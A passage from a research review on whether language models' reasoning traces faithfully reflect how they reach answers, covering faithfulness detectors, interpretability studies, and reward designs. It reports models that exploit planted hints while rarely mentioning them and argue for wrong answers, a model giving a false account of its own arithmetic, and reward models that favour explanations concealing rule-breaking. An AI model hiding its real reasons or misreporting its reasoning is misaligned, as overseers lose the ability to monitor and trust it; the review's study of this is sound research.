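Here α is at least 0 and less than 1. A sound step in a failed attempt gets a smaller penalty, and a lucky guess does less to reinforce the irrelevant steps before it.

Their outcome reward also discourages guessing. If the original model answers a share x₀ of questions correctly and a share y₀ wrongly, the reward is y₀ for a correct answer, −x₀ for a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer an answerable question. Answering therefore has a positive expected reward only if the model's chance of being right exceeds x₀ / (x₀ + y₀). For example, if the original model answers 60% of questions correctly and 30% wrongly, the threshold is two thirds.

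Gui and colleagues report 4.7 percentage points fewer wrong answers and 1.6 points more correct ones than with earlier reinforcement learning methods. The share of supported steps also rose substantially during training. This again measures grounding, and it requires one known set of necessary facts. Doctors could disagree about which of the patient's details a good reply must use, and several selections could support the same referral.

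In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) checked whether models that reason about images gave final answers that matched the conclusions in their traces. They call this match faithfulness, but say it doesn't establish what happened inside the model. When they started traces with misleading reasoning, some models still answered correctly while their traces supported a different answer. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy but made the traces less consistent with the answers.

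Adding consistency to the reward made traces agree with answers again. Zhao and colleagues also wanted models to resist misleading captions, so they trained on images with both correct and incorrect captions. This helped on its own, but combining it with the consistency reward made training unstable and risked a collapse into shortcuts. A consistency score allows shortcuts because a trace that only states the answer agrees with it perfectly.

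Collapse isn't inevitable. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, also rewarded agreement between trace and answer in vision-language models. Adding the consistency score directly to the correctness score could let whichever varies more within a GRPO group drown out the other. Cao and colleagues therefore computed a separate GRPO advantage for each and then combined them:

A = α × (task advantage) + β × (consistency advantage)

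The weights α and β set the importance of each part. On visual puzzles, the share of inconsistent responses from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 16.3% to 3.4%, while accuracy rose slightly. But the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, became less consistent and less accurate on one set of mathematics problems. On the puzzles, its accuracy rose by 12 percentage points, but 99.9% of its responses remained inconsistent. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models may not write enough meaningful reasoning for the reward to work on.

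They also found that when trace and answer disagreed, the answer was correct more often than the trace's conclusion. Something other than the stated reasoning must have helped produce many of those answers. Disagreement is therefore fairly strong evidence that a trace is unfaithful. Because a rationalization also agrees with the answer, agreement is only weak evidence of faithfulness. Training a model to make its trace and answer agree removes the stronger signal and may not change how the model reaches its answer.

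### Reading the model's activations

A detector with access to activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute for each token, may pick up information that the text leaves out. The simplest detector is a linear probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a label from activations. Two methods from 2026 instead track how activations change over the whole trace.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, call theirs VERITAS, although it has no connection to the training method for search agents. It uses the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The lens translates an activation h from layer ℓ into the words it would tend to make the model produce:

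word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

The matrix J contains the average effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the final layer at the same token and later ones. W is the matrix the model uses to turn final activations into scores for words, and norm is the model's rescaling step. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Wang and colleagues split each trace into five equal parts. For questions with both a faithful and an unfaithful trace, they subtracted the unfaithful trace's average activations from the faithful one's, at each layer and in each part. They then found the words whose directions under the lens best matched the difference. On one dataset, words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" were associated with faithful traces. A simple classifier used how strongly a new trace matched such words, where in the model the matches occurred, and how they changed over the trace.

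The classifier's balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 when Wang and colleagues took activations from Qwen3-4B and 0.737 when they used Llama 3.1 8B. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best competing methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644, respectively. The classifier also beat judges by a wide margin, but those judges were models with only 7 and 8 billion parameters. The judges scored between 0.44 and 0.67 on Shen and colleagues' data.

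Wang and colleagues fed each finished trace into Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.1 8B and recorded that model's activations. The traces came from many models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so most of the activations didn't come from the model that wrote the trace. In those cases, the activations show how a second model processes the text, and they depend only on the question and the trace. If two models wrote the same trace for different reasons, the detector would give both the same score, as a judge would. The detector can still find patterns in the text that judges miss. Examining the writer's computation requires the writer's own activations, which Wang and colleagues had only for the traces that Llama 3.1 8B both wrote and processed.

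SIFT, the detector that Mohammad and colleagues built, uses four simpler measurements. It tracks how much activations change from layer to layer and from token to token, how stable the model's attention is, and how early the activations reveal the final answer. A neural network turns these measurements into a score. Mohammad and colleagues don't treat finding the answer early in the activations as proof that a trace is unfaithful. This measurement also requires a single final answer, which the patient's advice doesn't have.

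Mohammad and colleagues trained SIFT, a detector, to keep its verdict when they paraphrased or translated a trace, since neither change should affect whether the trace is faithful. SIFT changed its verdict in 10% of such comparisons, while five other detectors did so in 25% to 31%. But SIFT gave no verdict on 51% of traces. It did not do significantly better than the average of four copies of a simpler detector that judged the same share of traces (p = 0.21). Its verdicts were also much less reliable on traces from models that were not in its training data.

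Some of the study's other claims deserve less weight. Mohammad and colleagues attribute over 80% of the detectors' instability to random differences between training runs, but their figures support this for only one of the six detectors. For the others, including SIFT, the share is about 30% or less. They also report activation-based results for GPT-4o and Claude 3, which they describe as accessible only through an API. An API doesn't let outsiders read activations.

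### Can labels reveal an internal process?

If a detector's training labels describe how a trace reads, the detector will learn to predict that, even if it uses activations. Four of Wang and colleagues' five test sets use Shen and colleagues' human labels, so good results on them don't show that the detector has found the process behind the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement also applies, because the annotators had no independent knowledge of how the models reached their answers. Their labels can serve as ground truth for whether an expert finds a trace suspicious, but not for what happened inside the model.

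Planted causes give better labels. Wang and colleagues' fifth test set, BonaFide, contains 1,016 traces from prompts with a misleading hint. All of them ended in the wrong answer the hint suggested, so the hint probably influenced most of them. A trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. The detector did best on this set, with balanced accuracies of 0.85 and 0.88. But a judge can read in the trace whether it acknowledges the hint, so a strong judge should do well without any activations. The small judges scored 0.58 and 0.43, which may be mostly because they were weak. SIFT's labels also came from planted cues and from experts who checked the traces, all on questions with a fixed answer.

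Planting a cause also tests only whether the trace reports that cause. A trace could correctly report that a friend's remark about acupuncture influenced the answer and still be wrong about why the model recommended a specialist.

### Planning a rhyme

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, provides internal evidence about creative writing without using faithfulness labels. The researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. They approximated the model's computation with features, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept, and traced how these features influenced each other and the words the model wrote.

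Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit", and when they added a feature for "green", it ended in "green". Intervening also changed the words leading up to the final word, so the model had selected the ending in advance and written the line to fit it.

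The evidence came from changing an internal state and seeing the poem change as predicted, so nobody had to judge whether an explanation sounded right, and the couplet didn't need a correct answer. The model wrote no reasoning trace, so the study didn't test one. But if a trace had included a plan to end on "rabbit", the researchers could have compared it with the internal plan.

In the same study, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. This explanation was false, but a judge would find nothing wrong with it.

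Later work suggests that models differ in how they write verse. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) developed causal criteria for planning in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* and applied them to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. They found that Gemma improvised on the same kind of poem, choosing the rhyme only when it got to the rhyming word. A trace describing a planned rhyme could therefore be accurate for one model and false for the other, even if both wrote the same couplet.

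Other researchers have applied similar tracing to written reasoning. Wang and colleagues say that *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026) detects errors using a map of the influences behind each step. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) compares a graph of the model's internal reasoning with one built from the text, which comes closer to testing faithfulness than detecting errors does. The Jacobian lens also continues this line of research, and Gurnee worked on both it and the verse study.

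To do the same for medical advice, a researcher would look for a feature that represents the long duration of the symptoms, suppress it, and see whether the referral disappears. This would test the claim about duration without rewriting the patient's message, but it would take far more work than a single reading by a judge. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were short.

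## Does rewarding only the output produce faithful reasoning?

Training might produce faithful reasoning without rewarding faithfulness. If reasoning improves outputs, then reinforcing good outputs also reinforces the traces that led to them, and the model should come to rely on its trace. Readers should then be able to learn more from the trace about how the model reached its output.

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) predicts on theoretical grounds that rewarding outcomes alone will lead a model to think when thinking raises its expected reward. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, suggest why those thoughts might also be informative. A model that writes down a professor's opinion can weigh it against other evidence, which may lead to more correct answers. When a professor's opinion changed DeepSeek-R1's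 answer, its trace described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but lacks the reasoning training. But a Llama model trained only to imitate R1's traces reached 48%, so a model can also learn the habit by imitation.

Other comparisons between finished models give conflicting results. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini scored 88% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54% on a measure of how necessary their reasoning steps were in school mathematics. The paper attributes the difference to reinforcement learning. However, it classified Grok-4's training partly by how the model behaved, because the developer had not disclosed it, which makes the argument somewhat circular. Han and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful, and suggest that outcome rewards produce accurate answers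 with incoherent "reasoning shells" around them. Finished models differ in many ways besides their rewards, so experiments that follow one model through training are more informative.

### Hint tests during training

Anthropic ran such an experiment in 2025, training an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and coding problems with outcome rewards and repeating the hint test along the way. The researchers expected harder tasks to make the model use its trace more, and therefore mention hints more often. The rate at which traces mentioned using a hint rose early, by a relative 63% on one benchmark and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, despite much more training.

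In a second experiment, the researchers planted hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded the model for choosing those answers. The model learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in over half of the test environments it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. It often argued for the wrong answer instead. The outcome reward taught the model to depend on the hint, but following a hint takes no reasoning, so mentioning it would not have increased the reward.

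Anthropic acknowledges that its multiple-choice questions were too easy to require a trace, and that a model might be unable to hide its reasons on harder ones. The exact percentages also depend on who grades the traces. In *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* (Redwood Research, 2026), two Claude models graded the same DeepSeek-R1 traces, and the newer model rated them far more faithful. A different judge might have put the plateau well above or below 28%, but would be less likely to remove it, assuming that one judge graded the whole training run.

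Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found a similar pattern in two small open models. Their score multiplies the rate at which a monitor caught the influence of a hint by the rate at which it correctly cleared other responses. During training on mathematics, the score rose by 0.11 in the first 300 steps and then fell by 0.04 over the next 500. The 0.11 comes from the best checkpoint in the early phase, which probably exaggerates the rise. One model averaged 0.21 after training on hard problems and 0.39 after training on easy ones, but it rarely solved the hard problems and so received few rewards to learn from.

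Training on instructions with strict constraints produced the largest early gain, 0.17. Of the four kinds of training data, these instructions are the closest to open-ended writing, but the tests were mostly exam questions with hints.

Xiong and colleagues also looked for signs that the models relied more on their traces. As monitorability rose, attention from the answer to the trace tended to fall, while attention to the prompt rose. But attention is only a rough guide to influence, and when the researchers changed the conclusion of a trace, the more monitorable versions of the larger model were more likely to change their answers to match.

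### Measuring reliance on the whole trace

A hint test covers one planted influence. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, instead measured how much the trace as a whole mattered. Their first score, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), turns the truncation test into a number. Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives its final answer o after seeing only the first k of the trace's T tokens:

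pₖ = p(o | x, z₁ … zₖ)

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the answer o and any other answer. The divergence is 0 when the distributions match and at most 1 with base-2 logarithms.

Suppose a trace has four tokens, and the probability of the final answer after each is 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The divergences from the last value are about 0.53, 0.53, 0.15 and 0, so CIR is about 0.30. If the probabilities are instead 0.85, 0.88, 0.9 and 0.9, they are close to the last value from the start, and CIR is about 0.001.

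CIR averages over all tokens, so like other truncation tests it can understate an early step that settled the answer.

The second score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), checks whether another model can reach an answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace, leaving z′, and ask GPT-4o-mini to follow the reasoning both with and without the question:

SR = 1 if answer(x, z′) = answer(z′), and 0 otherwise

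If a trace gives a rectangle's sides as 4 and 6 and says to multiply them, the verifier gets 24 with or without the question, so SR is 1. If the trace says only to apply the area formula, the verifier may get 24 with the question and no answer without it, in which case SR is 0. If three out of four traces pass, the average SR is 0.75. Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because a trace can pass with steps missing. Taken literally, the SR formula also gives 1 when the verifier finds no answer with or without the question.

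They trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks, including geometry, ciphers and number puzzles. CIR fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a separate set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Rewarding only the output can therefore make reasoning more faithful on some tasks, probably those the model can't learn without working through the steps.

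A further comparison supports that explanation. Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer immediately, without a trace. On tasks where the reasoning models ended with both scores below 0.15, they were on average about 5 points less accurate than the direct models. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. When the trace did not help, training sometimes removed the reasoning from it. For one number puzzle, a Llama model's trace shrank to "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

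Neither CIR nor SR can be applied directly to free-form text. The probability of producing one exact 300-word reply is practically zero with or without the trace, so pₖ, p_T and CIR are all near zero even if the trace strongly affects the reply. For CIR, a researcher could instead define pₖ as the probability that the reply refers the patient to a specialist. For SR, they could use a judge to compare the verifier's two answers.

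### Example traces and added rewards

Yu and colleagues tested two ways of raising the scores. The first was to precede reinforcement learning with a little supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce given examples. They chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write step-by-step solutions as if teaching a student. They then trained the model to reproduce the reasoning in these solutions but not the final answers.

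| Example traces | CIR after reinforcement learning | SR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to 50–63% with larger sets. The outcome reward was the same in every row, so how the model reasoned at the start strongly affected what the reward reinforced.

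The second remedy needs no example traces, because it adds one of the scores to the reward:

R = correctness + α × SR, or R = correctness + β × CIR

Weights of 1 worked best. To save computation, the researchers calculated CIR at ten points in the trace instead of at every token. Each reward raised its own score and generally raised the other as well, while accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise SR just by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

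These rewards make the answer depend on the trace and make the trace easier to follow. They don't measure whether the trace mentions every influence on the answer, so nudged reasoning of the kind Macar and colleagues found could still score well.

### Rewarding an output that has no correct answer

For advice or stories, training has to replace the correctness check with some other score for the output. One option is a preference model, which learns from pairs of outputs in which people have marked the better one. It gives each output a score r, and the usual training method fits the scores to this formula:

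P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

A reply that the preference model scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a 3-point lead raises that to 95%. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) used such scores to train small models on 7,500 real user requests. Each model wrote a reasoning trace and then a reply, and the preference model scored only the reply.

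*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to compare outputs directly. The judge sets out principles for the comparison, criticizes two pieces of writing, and scores each from 0 to 10. One response from the training group serves as the reference, and the others receive +1 if they beat it and −1 if they do not. The method was meant to avoid a weakness of preference models, which can reward a writer for adding long explanations of how well its text meets the request, even when the text does not meet it.

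Judges also have weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained with ordinary judges got rising scores from the training judge, but their scores from a stronger, gold-standard judge eventually fell.

A rubric splits the judgement into a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) adds up the points and divides by the total available:

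R = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / S_total

A rubric for the patient might give 5 points for recommending a specialist, 3 for suggesting an allergy test and 2 for listing warning signs. A reply that recommends a specialist and lists warning signs would earn 7 of the 10 points, or 0.7. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the model being trained grades its own medical answers against a rubric, so it doesn't need a separate reward model.

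When these methods score only the reply, the reward is R(x, o), so two different traces followed by the same reply get the same reward.

### When the reward model reads the explanation

Many replies contain an explanation, and some models write their reasoning in the same text as the answer. A reward model that scores this text can favour plausible explanations over faithful ones, as a judge can.

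*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) tests this question on Llama 3.1 8B with two tasks. In the first, the model answered multiple-choice algebra problems. The prompt included a "math book" containing the solution and an instruction not to use that solution. In the second, the model chose "his" or "her" for a person whose profession suggested a stereotype, with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes. The researchers could remove the solution or the profession and see how the answers changed.

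They first sampled 16 responses to each algebra problem and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This raised accuracy from 74.7% for a single response to 93.3%, but lowered the share of responses that admitted using the solutions from 2.2% to 1.2%. When the prompt didn't forbid using the solutions, the reward model scored correct responses highly whether or not they admitted it. When the prompt did forbid it, an admission lowered the score because it also revealed that the response had broken the rule.

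They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of responses that the reward model had chosen. DPO makes a model more likely to write the preferred response of each pair. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the forbidden information was present and did not acknowledge using it.

Their correction gives the reward model evidence about what caused the answer. For each response, they run the prompt again without the forbidden information. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the original response admitting that it used the information, and the reward model scores the response with that sentence included. One version adds the sentence after any change, and a narrower version adds it only if the correct or stereotypical answer disappears. This table gives the share of unfaithful explanations,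 based on the majority of 16 responses:

| Training | Algebra, smaller reward model | Algebra, larger reward model | Pronouns, smaller reward model | Pronouns, larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 27.6% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 35.8% | 39.0% | 12.4% | 26.0% |
| Correction after any change | 33.5% | 34.6% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Narrower correction | 29.9% | 34.3% | 4.4% | 15.2% |

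The correction reduced the damage in every case here, but on algebra the trained models remained less faithful than the original. The figure can also fall because the model uses the forbidden information less, without becoming more open about using it.

The same method could work for advice. A researcher could remove the friend's remark about acupuncture from the patient's message, sample new replies, and add to the reward model's input whether they still mention acupuncture. This requires at least one extra reply, and preferably many, for every response.

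Chua and Evans found a similar preference without an instruction that forbade the cue. They collected pairs of responses that gave the same cued answer, where only one response in each pair described the cue's influence. GPT-4o, acting as the reward model, scored the response without that description higher in 63% to 71% of untied pairs, depending on which model had written them. Choosing the shorter response favoured the unfaithful one even more often, in 69% to 82% of cases, so a length penalty could have a similar effect. The evidence is indirect, because Chua and Evans had no access to the reward models that developers use and did not train any models. A reward based only on the final answer would have scored both responses equally, so hiding the trace from the reward model removes an incentive to leave out the cue without creating one to mention it.

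### When the output barely needs the trace

Reasoning seems to improve writing much less than it improves mathematics. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three pairs of models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised scores by 0.3% to 1.2% on two writing benchmarks and by 7% to more than 200% on two mathematics benchmarks.

They also had Claude 4.5 Sonnet label the kinds of thinking in the traces. In mathematics, checking an answer and backtracking from a mistake contributed a great deal to correct solutions. In writing, the models mostly set subgoals and rarely checked or backtracked.

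Reasoning traces can help more when models are trained to produce them. Bhaskar and colleagues trained matching models with and without traces, and in their best case the trace raised the average on three chat benchmarks from 35.8 to 44.0. The effect on creative writing was less consistent, ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 4.8 among the four pairs first trained on example responses.

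The size of the benefit matters because an output reward can shape a trace only through the outputs that follow it. Let V(z) be the average reward of the outputs that the model writes after trace z:

V(z) = average of R(x, o) over outputs o drawn from p(o | x, z)

GRPO tends to reinforce traces whose V(z) is above the average for the prompt. If the model would write much the same advice after any trace, V(z) hardly varies, so the reward doesn't consistently reinforce any kind of trace. Traces then stay as faithful as earlier training left them, or their faithfulness drifts. Yu and colleagues' results fit this account, since tasks that started with high CIR and SR tended to end with high scores (rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.62).

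A small gain in quality doesn't prove that the trace has no influence, however. A plan can determine which of two equally good stories the model writes. V(z) is then the same for both plans, so the reward is the same whether the trace describes the choice accurately or not. Even when V(z) does vary, it measures how useful the trace is. If mentioning the sneezing leads the model to add a helpful allergy test, that trace will earn a higher reward, whether or not the sneezing had anything to do with the referral.

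Liu and colleagues tried to make reasoning more useful for writing. A writer model drafted a text, a judge criticized it, and the writer turned the criticism into first-person reflections before revising. Training on 3,000 of these examples, followed by reinforcement learning, raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 71.8 to 83.8 on one writing benchmark. The final stage rewarded the reflections as well as the output, but a version that rewarded only the output still reached 82.2.

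If the revisions result from the reflections, the output should depend on the trace more than before. But the examples also taught the model to present a judge's criticism as its own discovery, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that". A trained model could write such a phrase about a flaw it never detected, or about one it put into the draft so that it could fix it.

Liu and colleagues measured the quality of the writing and the use of reflection, but not whether the reflections were faithful. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how training with rubric rewards changes the faithfulness of traces. Bhaskar and colleagues' public code would be a practical starting point. A researcher could replace their preference model with a rubric and save the model being trained at several stages. Editing the same kinds of claims in its traces at each stage would then show whether its replies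 become more or less likely to follow the edits.

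## Can a reference text replace the missing correct answer?

A model can learn to exploit the weaknesses of the judges and preference models that score its writing. A reference text, such as a doctor's reply to a patient, allows training without either. Training needs only the probability the model assigns to that reply after reasoning, so the model doesn't have to reproduce it.

The model first samples a trace z for the prompt x. The training program then puts the reference text y after the trace, in place of the model's own output. The model processes this sequence once, which gives the probability pₜ of each of the n tokens of y, given the prompt, the trace and the earlier tokens of y. A likelihood reward combines these probabilities into one score for the trace.

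### From short answers to long texts

The simplest version, VeriFree, comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. It rewards a trace with the probability of the whole reference:

R = p(y | x, z) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

When exactly one string counts as correct, the model's probability of writing it after a reasoning trace equals the trace's average outcome reward. If the model would write the correct answer 30% of the time after a certain trace, marking its answers gives a reward of 1 for 30% of them and 0 for the rest. VeriFree gives the trace 0.3 directly, which removes the noise of sampling an answer. Zhou and colleagues trained on about 61,000 questions with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 67.2% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with 65.9% for a matching model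 trained with a separate verifier.

A doctor's reply is much longer. Suppose it has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.50 after trace A and 0.55 after trace B. The probability of the whole reply is then about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ after A and 1 × 10⁻⁵² after B. Trace B makes the reply more than 100 million times as probable, but both rewards are practically zero. VeriFree compares each reward with the average of the others in the group without rescaling the difference, so it would barely reinforce either trace.

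Taking the logarithm solves this problem, because it turns the product into a sum:

R = log p(y | x, z) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

Trace A now scores −138.6 and trace B −119.6, a difference of about 19. Dividing the sum by n gives the average log-probability, which stops long references from producing larger rewards than short ones. Some methods instead use perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of the average log-probability. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It equals 2.0 after trace A and 1.8 after trace B. *NOVER* (2025) builds its reward from perplexity and applies it to general tasks that turn one text into another.

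Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the token probabilities:

R = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

They average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them because one unexpected synonym can dominate a product. If the first of three tokens has a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.01, and the others stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the product is five times as large but the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. They also subtract the score that the reference gets without any trace and set negative results to zero, so a trace gets no reward if it makes the reference less probable. Across seven sets of questions, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.6%, compared with 49.4% for their reproduction of VeriFree.

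Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, score a group of G traces together. They want to raise the probability of the reference averaged over all the traces the model might write. The average of several logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, so rewarding each trace's log-probability only raises a lower bound on that goal. Their method, JEPO, gets closer by averaging before taking the logarithm:

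R = log [(p(y | x, z₁) + … + p(y | x, z_G)) / G]

Each trace's credit is this score minus the score of the group without that trace. In a group of only A and B, the score is −120.3. Trace B gets a credit of about +18.4 and trace A only −0.7, because one good trace is enough to raise the average. JEPO then rescales the credits and limits them to between −1 and 1.

| Reward | What it computes | Trace A | Trace B |
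|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | product of token probabilities | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁵² |
| Average token probability (RLPR) | mean of token probabilities | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Log-probability | sum of log-probabilities | −138.6 | −119.6 |
| JEPO | credit within the group of two | −0.7 | +18.4 |

### Learning the text instead of the reasoning

When training with VeriFree, log-probability or JEPO, one part of the update makes high-scoring traces more probable. The other part makes the reference text more probable after the trace, much as ordinary fine-tuning would.

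The second part can damage faithfulness. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a trace that ends with "a total of 7 apples" when the correct answer is 6. With a log-probability reward, the second part has the same weight for every trace, so it teaches the model to write 6 after reasoning that led to 7. They suspect that this reinforces a mismatch between reasoning and answer. VeriFree multiplies the second part by the probability of the reference, so a trace that makes 6 unlikely contributes little to it.

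That protection fails for long texts, because the probability of the reference is close to zero after every trace and the model learns almost nothing. Tang and colleagues found that long texts also need the second part more. On mathematics problems with short answers, JEPO worked best with little or no weight on this part. On proofs, a 70-billion-parameter model learned much more slowly with a low weight, and without this part its predictions of the reference proofs stopped improving at a worse level. They suggest that a trace for a short problem contains the solution steps, whereas a trace for a proof tends to be an outline, so the model still has to learn how to write the full proof.

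### Planning the next chapter of a novel

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, avoided the second part by using a separate writer. They collected 30 recent novels and gave a model a sketch of the story, a summary of earlier chapters, descriptions of the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. The model reasoned about this material and wrote a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model then measured how well the plan predicted the chapter that the novelist had written:

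improvement = 100 × [1 − perplexity(y | x, plan) / perplexity(y | x)]

This reward is called VR-CLI. A plan scored 0 if the improvement was below 0.05%, 0.5 if it was between 0.05% and 1%, 0.9 if it was between 1% and 2%, and 1 if it was 2% or more. A 2% improvement is larger than it seems, since it raises the log-probability of a 2,000-token chapter by about 40. Before training, the average plan made the chapter slightly harder to predict.

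In pairwise comparisons, people preferred chapters written from the trained model's plans on almost every measure. This supports the main assumption behind likelihood rewards on open-ended tasks, that a plan which helps predict a good text also helps write one.

Because the writer is frozen, it can't learn to produce the novelist's chapter without the plan. The reward can rise only if the plan changes the writer's predictions, so the plan affects the text. But the writer receives only the plan, so the reasoning before it could give any justification for the plan without affecting the reward.

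A plan can also help for uninteresting reasons. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) reports a lot of repetition in traces trained with this reward, and adds a contrastive term:

R = improvement for the right chapter − λ × improvement for a random chapter from another book

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Advice to use vivid dialogue would help predict almost any chapter, so the second term cancels much of its reward. Training with this term produced more varied plans. In the patient example, a similar penalty would apply to a trace that also makes replies to other patients more probable, such as one that only reminds the model to be polite and suggest seeing a doctor.

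### Which words depend on the reasoning?

Most words in a long text would be about equally likely after any trace. Once a reply says "ear, nose and", the next word is almost certainly "throat", whatever the reasoning was. In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) inspected reference texts from several fields and found that the probabilities of typically only 2–3% of tokens clearly varied with the quality of the trace. In a set of contract reviews, the share was often below 1%.

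One of their examples is a paragraph from a scientific paper that needs revising after reviewers' comments. One trace correctly works out that a section has moved and adjusts the paragraph, but omits the section numbers. Another gives up. Summing the log-probabilities of the tokens in the published revision gives a higher score to the trace that gave up, largely because the better trace made a single token, "2", less probable.

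The longer the text, the worse this gets. Suppose a good trace raises the probability of one important token by 0.5, while the probabilities of all n tokens fluctuate randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05. After averaging over the text and dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, the good trace's advantage is roughly

0.5 / (0.05 × √n)

This is 2 for a 25-token text but only 0.5 for a 400-token text. If the fluctuations are correlated, the advantage shrinks even faster.

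Xu and colleagues' Reasoning Reflection Reward (R3) gives more weight to tokens whose probabilities vary between traces. For each token j of the reference, they calculate the standard deviation σⱼ of its probability across the group's traces. The reward is then

R3 = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

wⱼ = e^(ωσⱼ) / (e^(ωσ₁) + … + e^(ωσₙ))

Here cⱼ is the token's probability after the trace, limited to a range of about 0.05 to 0.85, and ω controls how strongly the reward favours tokens whose probability varies between traces. With ω = 2, the highest value in the main experiments, a token with a standard deviation of 0.3 gets 1.8 times the weight of one that never varies. This difference is fairly small, so the limits on cⱼ may matter as much as the weights, because they remove small fluctuations in tokens that are nearly certain or nearly impossible after every trace.

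The standard deviations are also useful for studying faithfulness. They work like an intervention test in which the model's other traces serve as the edits. They show where in a text the reasoning makes a difference, but not which part of the trace is responsible.

R3 only compares traces within a group, so it can favour the least bad of 16 poor responses. In one run, the model stopped revising paragraphs altogether and still received high rewards. To prevent this, a frozen copy of the model writes up to ten yes-or-no checks for each prompt, based on the reference text. A rubric gate then applies two conditions to the final outputs:

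- At least one response in the group must pass each check.
- Each of the responses with the top 25% of R3 scores must pass at least 60% of the checks.

If a group fails either condition, training skips it but can return to the prompt later. When Xu and colleagues added the checks to the reward instead, the model performed worse and again stopped revising.

They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and had OpenAI's o4-mini compare its outputs with those of the untrained model. The table shows how often the trained model won, where 50% means no improvement:

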